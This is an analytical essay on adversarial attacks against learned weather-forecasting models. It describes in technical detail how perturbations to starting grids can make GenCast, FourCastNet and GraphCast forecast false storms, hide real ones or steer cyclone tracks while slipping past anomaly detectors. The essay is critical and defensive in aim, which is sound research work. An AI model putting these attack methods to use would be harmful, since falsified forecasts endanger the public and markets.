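# Whether image-style adversarial attacks are a realistic threat model for weather forecasting

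## How observations become a forecast, and where an attacker could interfere

Weather forecasting centres first estimate the present state of the atmosphere, then calculate how it will change over the coming days. For decades they did the second step with numerical weather prediction, in which a supercomputer solves the physical equations of the atmosphere. In the last few years they have added learned weather models, which are neural networks trained on past weather to forecast from a starting state without solving those equations. These models are fast and often more accurate than the older systems. But as with other neural networks, someone who knows a model's internals can often calculate a tiny change to its input that makes the output badly wrong. Security researchers call this an adversarial attack, and the best-known examples target image-recognition programs.

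*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) applied the technique to global weather models. Slightly altering the grid of numbers that Google's GenCast starts from made it forecast extreme weather that was not coming. Some argue that such attacks overstate the danger to real forecasts, because a real attacker would control only a few of the millions of observations, and those must pass several checks and be blended with other data before they affect the grid. Others argue that the danger is real, because a few influential observations, or one compromised channel that delivers the finished grid, would be enough.

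Imgrund and colleagues lean to the second view and would delay large-scale use of learned models unless centres can fully trust their data sources. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) give a more cautious assessment in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They know of no such attack on an operational system and think one would take substantial expertise and sustained effort, but they still recommend defences, partly because even the possibility of an attack could damage trust.

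### From instrument to forecaster

A forecast cycle begins with observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. Satellites measure temperature and humidity only indirectly, by recording radiation at different wavelengths. Space agencies calibrate these measurements and send them to forecasting centres over dedicated networks. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control. Most come from around 90 satellite instruments.

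Quality control relies heavily on comparing each observation with the background, the short forecast from the previous cycle that serves as a first guess of the current atmosphere. The difference between the observed and predicted values is called the departure. If a station reports 20 °C where the background predicts 14 °C, the departure is 6 °C. The comparison is useful because the background does not yet include the observation being tested. Centres also check whether an observation agrees with its neighbours and with earlier reports from the same place.

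Beyond these checks on single values, ECMWF compiles statistics of departures by instrument, data type and area, as *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes. Automatic alarms pick out unusual behaviour, and because other centres use much the same observations, staff can compare results to separate a local processing fault from a problem that affects everyone. The quality of some observations degrades every week, and sometimes every day. Staff therefore have a lot of practice in finding bad data, but a false report would arrive among many innocent faults, so they would have little reason to suspect malice at first.

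Data assimilation then combines the background with the new observations, weighting each by its expected error. ECMWF uses four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var). The result, called the analysis, is a gridded estimate of the current atmosphere, and both physical and learned models start their forecasts from it. A short forecast from the analysis becomes the background for the next cycle, so an error in the analysis can persist after the observation that caused it, although new observations keep correcting it.

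At the end of the chain, a forecaster decides what to tell the public. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that hurricane forecasters increasingly use AI to make their predictions.

### Which learned models now run, and what they start from

ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), runs as a single forecast and as an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that helps users judge the uncertainty. ECMWF put version 2 of both into operation on 12 May 2026, alongside an upgrade of its physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) (ECMWF, 2026). It stopped its experimental runs of four outside models, including Google's GraphCast, the same day. In early December the AIFS ensemble was still the centre's operational medium-range AI ensemble, while a version for forecasts up to six weeks ahead was running experimentally,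 according to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). ECMWF had tentatively planned version 3 for the last quarter of the year (ECMWF, 2026).

The AIFS ensemble runs four times a day and forecasts 15 days ahead. According to ECMWF, its starting state is the initial condition of the IFS control run, interpolated from a grid of about 0.1 degrees to one of about 0.25 degrees. The input includes wind, temperature and other variables at 14 pressure levels, humidity at 12 of them, and surface, wave and soil fields. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes version 1, in which the control member starts from the 4D-Var analysis and the other members start from perturbed states of the physical ensemble.

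The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) in December 2025, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. It is a version of GraphCast that NOAA trained further on its own data. Version 1.1 took effect on 27 July 2026 and added training on four years of analyses from NOAA's Global Data Assimilation System (GDAS), according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026). GraphCastGFS, a closely related adaptation, gives an idea of the input. It reads two GDAS analyses, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, according to its *Introduction*.

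NOAA also runs a learned ensemble, AIGEFS, and a hybrid that pools its 31 members with the 31 members of the physical ensemble, GEFS. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the hybrid forecasts better than either ensemble alone. An attack tuned to a neural network might not affect the physical members, so the hybrid can expose an error peculiar to the network. But the learned members use the same perturbed initial conditions as the physical ones, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. The hybrid helps much less if those shared conditions are false in a way that would mislead any good model.

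All these systems therefore depend on an assimilation step. The slides *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) state that operational AIFS "still has a hard dependency on 4D-Var". ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* reports that version 1 of AIFS did worse when it started from analyses made with the upgraded IFS, with errors in temperature near the ground up to 20% larger. The network needed further training because the statistical character of the analyses had changed, even though they were not wrong and nobody had tampered with them. ECMWF also has a model that forecasts directly from observations, without a separate assimilation step, but its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) presents this model as a real-time prototype.

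### The attack on images

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns a label. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x. To choose δ, the attacker defines a loss L, which is small when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and looks for the δ that minimises L(x + δ). A budget limits the size of δ. A common budget lets each brightness value change by at most ε, an amount too small for a person to notice.

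The gradient of the loss shows how to spend this budget. For each pixel i it gives a number gᵢ, the rate at which L rises as that pixel gets brighter. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

The attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full ε, down where gᵢ is positive and up where it is negative. This lowers the loss by ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. In practice, attackers usually take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and trimming the total change to stay within the budget.

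Such small changes have a large effect because they add up across many values. Suppose the image has n values and each |gᵢ| is about m. The chosen perturbation lowers the loss by εnm, because every change pushes the loss in the same direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so its typical effect is only εm√n. The attack is therefore √n times as strong as noise. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the ratio is about 390. A single weather state on the one-degree grid used with GenCast has more than 5 million values, so the ratio would be over 2,000. These figures are upper limits, since real gradients are uneven and the approximation fails for larger changes.

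An image attack changes pixels to alter the label a model assigns. The equivalent attack on a weather model, a grid-space attack, directly changes the gridded starting state to alter some feature of the forecast, such as the wind speed over London two days ahead.

The attack is strong because it changes a very large number of values at once, so its effect depends heavily on how many values an attacker can reach and which ones. If an attacker can change only one value in a thousand, with the same limit on each, the effect falls to a thousandth of its original size when all the gradients are equal. It falls by less if those values are the ones that most affect the forecast.

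### Five parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can change, knows, and must avoid triggering. Here it has five parts: goal, access, knowledge, budget and detection. Imgrund and colleagues use three (goal, capabilities and constraints), but using five helps because an attack can be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another.

An attacker may want to invent a storm, hide a real one, or just make forecasts less accurate. Mahendran and colleagues suggest money as a motive, since expected weather affects prices in energy, agriculture and commodities trading. A trader might profit from a modest error in regional wind forecasts, which is presumably easier to produce than a false forecast of a hurricane hitting a chosen city on a chosen day.

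An attacker's access is the set of values they can alter and the point in the cycle where they can alter them. Their knowledge is what they know about the system under attack. A white-box attacker has the model's design and weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. White-box knowledge is a fair assumption for many learned weather models because developers publish them. ECMWF, for example, has released the weights of its experimental six-week model. An attacker who alters observations also needs to know about the assimilation system, which processes the data before it reaches the forecast model.

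The attacker's budget must specify how the change is measured as well as how large it can be. A limit on the change at each grid point permits different attacks from a limit on the average change over the whole globe. Detection covers the checks that the attacker has to get past. For images, this is usually a person looking at the picture for anything odd. A forecasting centre has departure statistics, alarms and comparisons with other centres, and after a few days it can also compare its forecast with the actual weather.

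The positions an attacker might hold differ most in access, and in what stands between the altered values and the model.

| Position | What the attacker controls | What stands between the change and the model's input | How well the image attack describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image attacker | Every pixel, within a small budget | Nothing | It is the original case |
| Holder of one station | A few values at one place in each report | Quality control, then assimilation with the background and neighbouring data | Poorly |
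| Holder of one satellite's data | Many radiation measurements along the satellite's track, which can cover the globe in about 12 hours | Quality control, then assimilation with the background and many other instruments | In part: wide coverage, but only indirect control of the grid |
| Holder of the analysis file | Every value in the starting grid | Any checks that the recipient makes on the file | Very closely |
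| Holder of the published forecast | The forecast itself | Nothing, because the model has already run | Not at all: no gradient is needed |

An attacker who can rewrite the published forecast doesn't need machine learning, because they can type in any storm they want. The defences are ordinary computer security and the fact that other centres also publish forecasts.

The analysis file is the point at which a real attack would be nearly the same as the laboratory one. The analysis feed carries this file to people who run forecast models from it, including some outside the centre that made it. ECMWF's member states can also use its description of the current atmosphere to launch their own services, and the centre publishes the software components of AIFS so that others can run the model. An attacker who altered one recipient's copy would not affect ECMWF's own forecast. That limits the harm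 and gives the recipient a forecast to compare with its own. Mahendran and colleagues stress that centres normally secure, validate and monitor the data their models use, so tampering would typically require a breach of hardware, transmissions or software centres. They do not rule out that a state might manipulate its own satellites.

### Changing numbers and changing the world

Security researchers distinguish attacks on the numbers a model reads from attacks that someone could carry out in the world. For example, a malware detector may reduce each file to a list of numbers. An attacker who has the detector's gradient can find a change to the list that makes the detector classify the file as harmless, but there may be no working program with that altered list. Researchers call the lists of numbers the feature space and the actual files the problem space. An attack is realizable if some object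 in the problem space produces the numbers it requires.

In weather forecasting the actual objects are observations, and the processing that turns them into numbers is quality control followed by assimilation. Write this processing as a function A that turns a set of observations y into an analysis A(y). An observation-space attack changes the measurements to y + e, where e is nonzero only for the observations the attacker controls. The analysis then changes by

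δ = A(y + e) − A(y).

A reachable perturbation is a change that an attacker can produce by supplying false observations. A grid-space attack searches all perturbations within its budget, including unreachable ones.

The grid-space result is a worst case only if every perturbation a real attacker could cause fits within the grid budget. A false report that survives quality control might shift the analysis near one place by more than a tight budget allows, while leaving most of the globe unchanged.

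Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they changed values on the grid, whereas an attacker controls only the observations before assimilation. They respond that they kept the perturbation small enough to represent the influence of a single satellite, let it act only as added noise, and tested it against a detector stronger than those that forecasting centres use. This is a reasonable defence of the perturbation's size, but a weaker one of its pattern, because the optimiser could choose a separate value for every variable at every grid point, which a satellite operator cannot do.

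## What attacks on the gridded starting state have shown

Imgrund and colleagues made GenCast forecast violent winds, extreme heat and torrential rain over cities around the world. Other researchers have attacked other learned models by altering the gridded starting state, using different definitions of a believable change.

### How the attack on GenCast works

GenCast reads two grids, one for the present atmosphere and one for 12 hours earlier, and forecasts the grid 12 hours ahead. To go further it reads its own forecast as input, so a two-day forecast takes four steps. The attacker adds a perturbation to each of the two starting grids. Write f for the forecast, X₀ and X₋₁ for the present and earlier grids, and δ₀ and δ₋₁ for the perturbations. The attack tries to

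minimise L( f(X₀ + δ₀, X₋₁ + δ₋₁) )

subject to mean(δᵥ) = 0 and sd(δᵥ) ≤ ε for every variable v.

Here δᵥ is the part of a perturbation that changes one variable, such as temperature, and sd is its standard deviation over the grid. The loss L is a single number computed from the forecast over a chosen region. For a false gale over London, for example, L is the negative of the lowest wind speed among the grid points between 51° and 52° north and within 1° of the Greenwich meridian. Minimizing L raises that lowest speed, and so raises the wind across the whole box. Other losses can add rain or heat to the forecast, or hide a real storm.

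Under the first constraint, the changes to each variable must average zero over the globe, so an attacker who warms some places has to cool others. Imgrund and colleagues chose this constraint because an attacker would influence only a limited part of the data. The second constraint limits the standard deviation of the changes over the whole globe to ε, so a perturbation concentrated on 1% of the grid points could be about ten times ε there. After each step of the search, the algorithm subtracts the mean and, if the standard deviation exceeds ε, shrinks the perturbation to meet the limit.

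The search needs the gradient of the loss, which is hard to compute for GenCast. GenCast is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a plausible weather state remains. Each 12-hour step takes 40 rounds of noise removal, so a two-day forecast takes 160, and tracing the gradient back through all of them takes too much computation. The randomness also makes the search harder, because a perturbation that works with one draw of the noise may fail with another.

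As a shortcut, earlier attacks on diffusion models picked one noise level at random and had the network remove all the remaining noise at once, as it does in training. But a perturbation can change the forecast a lot at high noise levels and barely at all when little noise remains and the forecast is nearly settled, so gradients from a single random level are erratic. Imgrund and colleagues divided the range of noise levels into two intervals, drew one level from each, and ran the network through both, the noisier level first. This cut the two-day forecast from 160 rounds to eight. The search took 50 steps, each with fresh noise, so the perturbation had to work across many draws. They also averaged recent gradients and made the steps smaller as the search went on.

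To measure each part's contribution, the researchers removed the parts in turn on 200 combinations of target and budget. With the one-leap shortcut, the attack kept 59% of its effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rain. Without the refinements to the search steps, it kept 89%, 93% and 54%. With both changes, it kept only 18% of its effect on rain. A model's resistance to a crude attack is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a better one.

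### What it did to the forecasts

The experiments used ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF made by running data assimilation over old observations. Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and picked a random time in 2022 for each. They perturbed the one-degree grids of 65,160 points from two days earlier, with separate attacks for wind, temperature and rain. They then measured the change in the median forecast of a five-member GenCast ensemble.

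They set a high threshold for extreme weather. For each place and year, they found the largest departure from what is normal for the date, then took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima and averaged it over the globe. A typical place would pass this threshold about once a century. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, applied the same definition to rain and got a threshold of about 67 mm in 12 hours.

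On average, the attack pushed wind and temperature past their thresholds when it raised the noise in the starting state by about 0.08%, and rain when it raised the noise by less than 0.05%. At the largest budget, an increase of 0.25%, it added an average of 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) to the wind speed, 24.6 °C to the temperature and 221 mm to the rainfall over 12 hours. A forecaster might well question a forecast that made a city 25 °C warmer than expected. The smaller budgets are more worrying because they produced extreme forecasts that were less implausible.

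The perturbations are larger than the percentages suggest, because the percentages give the rise in total noise and independent errors combine through their squares. Adding a perturbation of standard deviation ε to background error of standard deviation σ gives a total of √(σ² + ε²). For that total to exceed σ by 0.25%, ε must be about 7% of σ. Increases of 0.08% and 0.05% correspond to about 4% and 3%. Ueyama and colleagues give the budget in the original code as 0.07 in normalised units, which fits this reading. These are still small changes. Nothing in the method limits the attack to one value in a thousand, although the abstract of the GenCast study describes the perturbations as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements.

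Imgrund and colleagues compared the new attack with two existing attacks on diffusion models: AdvDM, from work on stopping image generators from copying an artist's style, and DP-Attacker, from work on robot control. Neither reached the thresholds for wind or rain within the 0.25% limit, and only DP-Attacker reached the one for temperature. A statistical test for excess noise detected most of the perturbations these two needed, but at most about 3% of those from the new attack.

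Attacks on places farther from the equator needed somewhat larger perturbations, although these stayed within the limit even for the hardest targets. Imgrund and colleagues suspect this is because the grid points are closer together towards the poles. Their use of one worldwide threshold may also contribute, since 67 mm of rain in 12 hours is less unusual in the tropics than in northern Europe.

Ueyama and colleagues later reran the attack as a comparison for their own method, in a study of whether small physical interventions could weaken extreme rain. They took all 219 events in 2022 that passed the rain threshold and tried to remove the forecast rain from a box extending 2° either side of each. They changed only temperature and wind, and only in the later of GenCast's two input grids, 12 hours before the target time. The forecast rain in the box almost disappeared. The attack therefore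 doesn't need to change humidity or the earlier grid, at least over this shorter period. In cases in India and Mozambique, the attack removed the rain without affecting neighbouring areas, which they consider physically unrealistic. Their own method moved some of the rain into neighbouring areas.

#### Hiding real disasters

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide or move three historical events, using the full 0.25% budget two and a half days before each peaked.

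Cyclone Amphan struck India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast correctly forecast that the storm would intensify and bring heavy rain. After the attack, GenCast forecast no rain in the target region. In the intermediate steps, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and weakened before it reached land, so a forecaster checking them would have seen a plausible sequence of events.

An attack on a forecast of the 2006 European heat wave targeted only the eastern part of the hot area, but it also removed the extreme heat from adjacent areas. The altered forecast was far too cold, with 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea at the peak of the heat wave. According to the paper, an attacker could aim for a particular temperature instead of the lowest one possible.

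The third event was Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The loss favored weaker wind at the real landfall site near New Orleans and stronger wind at another location, and the forecast track moved to that location. The track followed the storm's lowest pressure, which was not part of the loss, so the attack had moved more than the storm's winds. These three chosen events show that such forecasts are possible, but they don't provide a general success rate for hiding disasters.

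### Local targets and natural-looking patterns

Imgrund and colleagues treated a perturbation as realistic if it was small compared with ordinary error. But a small perturbation could still look wrong, because weather values tend to be similar at neighbouring places and at successive times in one place. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to preserve these similarities. The attack is also meant to move the forecast at a chosen place to a chosen value without changing the forecast elsewhere.

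FABLE splits the data into smooth and detailed parts with a wavelet transform. For two neighbouring values a and b, the smooth part is (a + b)/√2 and the detail is (a − b)/√2. Doing this in time, latitude and longitude gives eight components, ranging from smooth in all three dimensions to detailed in all three. The attack perturbs these components and then rebuilds the grid. Its loss is the mismatch between the forecast and the attacker's target plus a penalty on the changes. The penalty weight is 0.8 for components that are detailed in one dimension, 0.5 for two and 0.2 for all three, which steers the attack towards fine detail. Deng and colleagues justify this by proving that, if the smooth part carries at least as much of the signal as the detail, changing the detail has a lower worst-case effect on the correlation between successive values than changing the smooth part by the same maximum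 size.

The attack was tested on two models much simpler than an operational system. One, CLCRN, used 12 days of data to forecast daily temperature or rain for the next 12 days at 1,320 points across North America. The other was a version of NVIDIA's global model FourCastNet, adapted for the test to read a single variable at 2,048 points about 5.6° apart. The goal was to shift temperature forecasts by 9 to 10 °C, and to change rain forecasts from ordinary to the top 5%, or from very wet to dry.

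The results varied a lot between models and variables. The comparisons below use the study's standardised units.

- **Temperature in CLCRN:** FABLE missed its targets by 0.37, about the same as a simpler gradient attack called ALA (0.36). It disturbed the forecast elsewhere by 1.3, against 2.4 for ALA.
- **Temperature in the adapted FourCastNet:** FABLE changed the input less than half as much as ALA did. But it missed its targets by 3.0, against 0.6, and disturbed the rest of the forecast more (21.6 against 14.5).
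- **Rain in CLCRN:** FABLE missed its targets by 69.4. The best of the attacks missed by 63.0 and random noise by 69.0, though the noise did far more damage to the rest of the forecast.

None of these attacks steered CLCRN's rain forecasts much better than noise did, whereas rain was the easiest of the three variables to manipulate in GenCast. The models, data and targets all differ, but the contrast is enough reason not to assume that every learned model is as easy to manipulate as GenCast.

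The budget also means something quite different here. FABLE could change any single value by up to 2.5 standard deviations, measured over all places and times. For temperature in the ERA5 data, one standard deviation is 21 °C because it covers the poles and the tropics in every season, so the limit allows a change of more than 50 °C at one point. The actual changes were far smaller, averaging roughly 0.2 °C in the adapted FourCastNet, but mostly because of the penalty, not the limit. Deng and colleagues ran three general-purpose anomaly detectors on the altered temperature data. One detected only 7% of FABLE's inputs. Another detected 95%, but about a third of its alarms were false.

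In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet on a quarter-degree grid with 20 variables, trying to make its 24-hour forecast look like the weather five days after the start. An attack with no limits succeeded, but they call it impractical because a meteorologist could readily spot the discrepancies. Their main method, WAAPO, aims for realism by restricting the perturbation to chosen variables and a chosen region. It also penalises values beyond a realistic maximum and abrupt changes between neighbouring points.

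When WAAPO changed only near-surface temperature, it altered the temperature forecast almost as well as the unlimited attack did. When it was also restricted to a patch over South America, it changed the forecast there but did not reproduce the intended temperature pattern. Arif and colleagues think the forecasting model dilutes local changes by mixing information between places. Without the smoothness penalty, the outline of the patch was plainly visible. Arif and colleagues show the effect on forecasts as maps and give no error scores over many cases, so it is hard to say how reliably the attack works.

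They consider a change to one variable stealthier than a change to many. But it might be easier to catch, because temperature, pressure and wind are physically linked, and a large change in one alone can make them inconsistent. Imgrund and colleagues' attack does not enforce those links either, and they accept that a check for physical inconsistency might detect it.

Arif and colleagues also report that their perturbations were smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 in standardised units. The overall magnitude of the temperature-only perturbation was 0.565 times that of the noise, and the South American one was 0.105 times. But their formula for the noise covers all 20 variables at about a million grid points, while WAAPO changed only one variable, and in the South American case at only 60,000 points. The typical change to the values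 WAAPO altered was therefore about 0.76 in the first case and 0.59 in the second, around twice the size of the noise. If one unit is about 21 °C, as in FABLE's ERA5 data, these are changes of 12 to 16 °C. An error that large in the starting temperature over much of South America would not be subtle.

### Steering a cyclone's track

An attacker may care more about a hurricane's forecast track than about the wind at one grid point. Learned models such as GraphCast forecast grids of wind, pressure and temperature, and a separate program then looks for cyclones in them. One such program, TempestExtremes, searches for low-pressure centres with warm cores and links them into a track. It uses fixed rules that provide no gradient for an attacker to follow.

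Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, got round this by training a neural network to imitate the program. Cyclones occupy fewer than one grid point in 10,000 at any time, so a network that never reported one would be right almost everywhere. They therefore marked a small disc around each cyclone in the training data, with values that decrease with distance from the centre.

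The method, Cyc-Attack, works backwards from the cyclone track the attacker wants. It first alters GraphCast's forecast until the imitation network detects a cyclone along that track. It then searches for changes to GraphCast's two starting grids that would produce a forecast similar to the altered one, and refines those changes using the imitation network again. Only these later stages attack the starting state, and an attacker who stopped after the first would need control of the finished forecast.

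Deng and colleagues tested Cyc-Attack on ten major cyclones from ERA5 at one-degree resolution, with forecasts up to nine and a half days ahead. A target track counted as produced if at least half its points lay within 2° of the forecast track at the same times. When the attacker changed the starting grids, Cyc-Attack produced 65% of the target tracks, and 24% of the tracks in the altered forecasts were false alarms. The figures for ALA were 4% and 64%. When the attacker changed the forecast itself, Cyc-Attack produced 75% of the target tracks, with 8% false alarms. Deng and colleagues suggest that no permitted change to the two starting grids would make GraphCast produce some of these altered forecasts.

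For Hurricane Zeta (2020), the attack's success depended heavily on the average distance between the target path and the original track. At 755 km, the original storm vanished from the forecast but no storm appeared on the new path. At 480 km, the storm matched a few points at the start of the new path before veering away. At 240 km and 180 km, the attack succeeded. It could also simply erase the storm. In this one case, hiding a hurricane was easier than moving it far away.

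Cyc-Attack concentrates its changes near the original and target tracks, smooths them, and is designed to avoid suspicious zigzag paths. It can still change any value by up to three standard deviations. To check realism, Deng and colleagues compared the altered inputs with the range of values in data for 285 cyclones. Wind and pressure stayed within that range, but geopotential, which indicates the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, exceeded it. They describe the excess as slight and expect a tighter limit to remove it. But when converted to height, the highest altered value was about 430 metres above the highest in the comparison data at the 500 hPa level, and about 770 metres above it at 300 hPa. The test is also lenient, because a value that is normal in the tropics would pass even over Greenland.

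They also built a detector that learned the usual patterns in clean inputs. When set to pass 95% of clean data, it flagged all of ALA's inputs but only 30% of Cyc-Attack's. Tuning the detector on examples of Cyc-Attack raised the latter rate to 80%. When set to pass 99% of clean data, it flagged none of Cyc-Attack's inputs, with or without tuning. These rates are rough because the test used only ten cyclones.

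### What each attacker could change

All these studies perturbed finished gridded data, mostly from ERA5. None altered an observation and then recomputed the analysis, so they don't show whether an attacker could produce the same perturbations by tampering with observations.

| Study | Model | What the attacker could change | Limit on the change | Sent through assimilation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
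| Imgrund and colleagues | GenCast | All variables at every grid point, in both starting grids | Zero mean; standard deviation up to about 7% of the background error's | No |
| Ueyama and colleagues, rerun of the same attack | GenCast | Temperature and wind at every grid point, in one of the two input grids | Standard deviation up to 0.07 in normalised units | No |
| Deng and colleagues, FABLE | CLCRN and an adapted FourCastNet | The model's single input variable, at every point and all 12 input times | 2.5 standard deviations per value, with a penalty that favours fine detail | No |
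| Arif and colleagues, WAAPO | FourCastNet | Near-surface temperature, either worldwide or in a patch over South America | Penalties for extreme values and abrupt changes | No |
| Deng and colleagues, Cyc-Attack | GraphCast with TempestExtremes | Pressure, wind, temperature and geopotential at selected levels, in both starting grids | Three standard deviations per value | No |

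## Whether the grid budget matches control of one satellite

Imgrund and colleagues changed the grid directly, but they describe the result as something an attacker could do with a single weather satellite. They put it more strongly in their talk slides: "One satellite is enough to control the forecast." They estimated how much noise one satellite might add to the grid, then let the attack use any perturbation within that limit, without simulating the satellite's data.

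### From one satellite to a limit on noise

About 100 meteorological satellites feed ECMWF's assimilation system, so an average one should account for roughly 1% of the total observation error. Observation error is usually larger than background error, so that share should exceed 1% of the background error. Imgrund and colleagues set their limit at 0.25%, which they call conservative. They allow changes at every grid point because a polar-orbiting satellite passes over each one about twice a day.

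The rough count of about 86 satellites comes from ECMWF's documentation of ERA5 and includes every satellite ERA5 has used over several decades, many of which stopped working long ago. Modigliani and colleagues count about 90 satellite instruments in use today, and one satellite can carry several. If those 90 flew on 45 satellites, an average satellite would account for about 2% of the total. A smaller count would therefore make the limit more cautious than Imgrund and colleagues supposed.

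It is harder to defend the step from a share of the error to a share of the influence. Assimilation gives an observation less weight the larger its expected error. With one observation and one background value, the observation's weight is

w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²),

where σ_b and σ_o are the standard deviations of the background and observation errors. This follows from the weighting rule in Bormann's *Observation errors* (2026), a training lecture from ECMWF. Imgrund and colleagues cite an earlier version, Bormann's *Observation errors* (2015), to show that observation errors exceed background errors, which it reports for most satellite data. But the same fact reduces a satellite's weight. If the observation error is twice the background error, w is 1/5, and a false change of 1 °C moves the analysis by 0.2 °C. Centres often reduce the weight further by assuming larger errors than they have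 estimated, because assuming errors that are too small can make the analysis worse than the background.

Competing data further reduce a satellite's influence. Suppose several equally accurate sources measure the same value, each with an error twice that of the background. A typical error in one source then changes the analysis by about 40% of σ_b if it is the only source, 14% if there are ten sources and 2% if there are 100. Real satellites measure different things, so no single case fits them all, but the figures give a scale for judging the limit.

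The volume of data is also a poor guide to influence. Satellites supply about 90% of assimilated data, according to Imgrund and colleagues, but account for 70% of the observations' impact on 24-hour forecasts, according to ECMWF slides from 2018. Some instruments mainly provide information about temperature, others about humidity or wind near the sea surface, and Modigliani and colleagues report that forecasting systems still need more wind information. The attack on GenCast, by contrast, can change wind at every level as freely as temperature.

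The claim about global coverage holds up better. ERA5 assimilates observations in 12-hour windows, according to ECMWF, so one polar orbiter can supply data from nearly everywhere for each analysis. (Imgrund and colleagues illustrate coverage with a map of three satellites' tracks.) Centres thin these data, but in one of Bormann's examples the remaining observations are 120 km apart, close to the spacing of a one-degree grid at the equator.

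Vertical coverage is much weaker. GenCast's grid has about 80 values at each point, for different variables and heights. Most satellite data are radiation measurements, which typically reflect conditions across a deep layer of the atmosphere and could result from many different atmospheric states (ECMWF, 2020). An attacker who falsifies these measurements can influence estimates of the air above almost any place on Earth, but cannot set each of the 80 values separately.

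### What the 0.25% measures

Imgrund and colleagues express their limit as an "increase in noise" of 0.25%, measured against the standard deviation of the background error. This could mean the added noise or the growth in total noise. The difference is large because the variances of independent errors add. The table gives three readings, where σ is the standard deviation of the background error and ε is that of the perturbation.

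| What equals 0.25% | ε as a share of σ | Rise in total variance | ε if σ is 1 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added noise, as a share of σ | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 0.0025 °C |
| The rise in total variance | 5% | 0.25% | 0.05 °C |
| The rise in total standard deviation | 7.1% | 0.5% | 0.07 °C |

The results charts plot an "increase in noise" from zero to 0.25%, which suggests growth in the total. The budget of 0.07 that Ueyama and colleagues report from the original code also suggests this, if its unit is the background error. But they call the units normalised, which could also mean units of a variable's whole natural variability. That variability is about 21 °C for temperature in ERA5, so 0.07 would allow a standard deviation of about 1.5 °C, far more than the limit described in the paper.

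If ε were 0.25% of σ, the limit would be cautious even for one of 100 equal satellites, whose ordinary errors change the analysis by about 2% of σ. A limit of 7% of σ is not clearly cautious. To change the analysis that much, one satellite among 100 would need errors three to four times their usual size, while one among ten would need errors only half their usual size. The word "conservative" fits better if the original 1% is a share of the variance, because the standard deviation of one satellite's contribution would then be 10% of the total, which is more than 7%. Imgrund and colleagues do not specify whether the 1% is a share of the variance.

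They also had to estimate σ, so they ran GenCast one step ahead from past states, compared each forecast with the ERA5 state 12 hours later, and averaged the variance of the differences over all grid points. This only approximates the true background error, since ECMWF's background comes from its physical model and nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. A global average also hides local differences. Where dense observations make the background accurate, the same ε is a larger share of the local error.

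The claim that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements probably comes from a confusion of units. The average increase in noise needed to produce an extreme forecast is below 0.1%, but the algorithm adjusts every value in both of GenCast's starting grids. Each grid has more than 5 million values, and 0.1% of them would be only about 5,000. Imgrund and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker can modify only a small fraction of the values at each grid point, but the algorithm doesn't enforce this limit.

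### Why a limit on size is not enough

Real satellites add errors to the analysis every day without causing false hurricane forecasts, because errors that nobody chose mostly cancel out. An attacker needs errors in a particular pattern. A satellite's usual share of the error roughly indicates how large a false signal could be, but not whether an attacker could arrange it in that pattern.

Imgrund and colleagues write the altered state as the true state plus two random terms, one for natural noise with variance σ² and one for the attacker with variance ε². The second term has the right size, but the attack searches for the most harmful perturbation rather than drawing one at random. Because the attack can choose millions of values, its perturbation can have thousands of times the effect of random noise of the same size.

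If the attack really did change only one value in a thousand, each of those values could move 32 times as far, or about 2.2σ when ε is 7% of σ, without raising the overall standard deviation. If all values affected the forecast equally, the attack would still keep only about 3% of its effect, because at a fixed ε the effect grows with the square root of the number of values changed. It would keep more if the attacker could pick the most sensitive values. Someone who controlled a satellite could change far more than one value in a thousand, but would have to move many of them together.

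### The test for extra noise

Imgrund and colleagues also argue that a forecasting centre would be unlikely to notice the attack. Their evidence is a chi-square test, which checks whether a set of errors varies more than it should. For n values with errors eᵢ and known standard deviations σᵢ, the test calculates

T = Σ (eᵢ/σᵢ)².

Without an attack, T has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √(2n). Extra noise raises the mean to n(1 + ε²/σ²). With 5 million independent values, the standard deviation without an attack is 0.063% of n, so the test can detect small increases.

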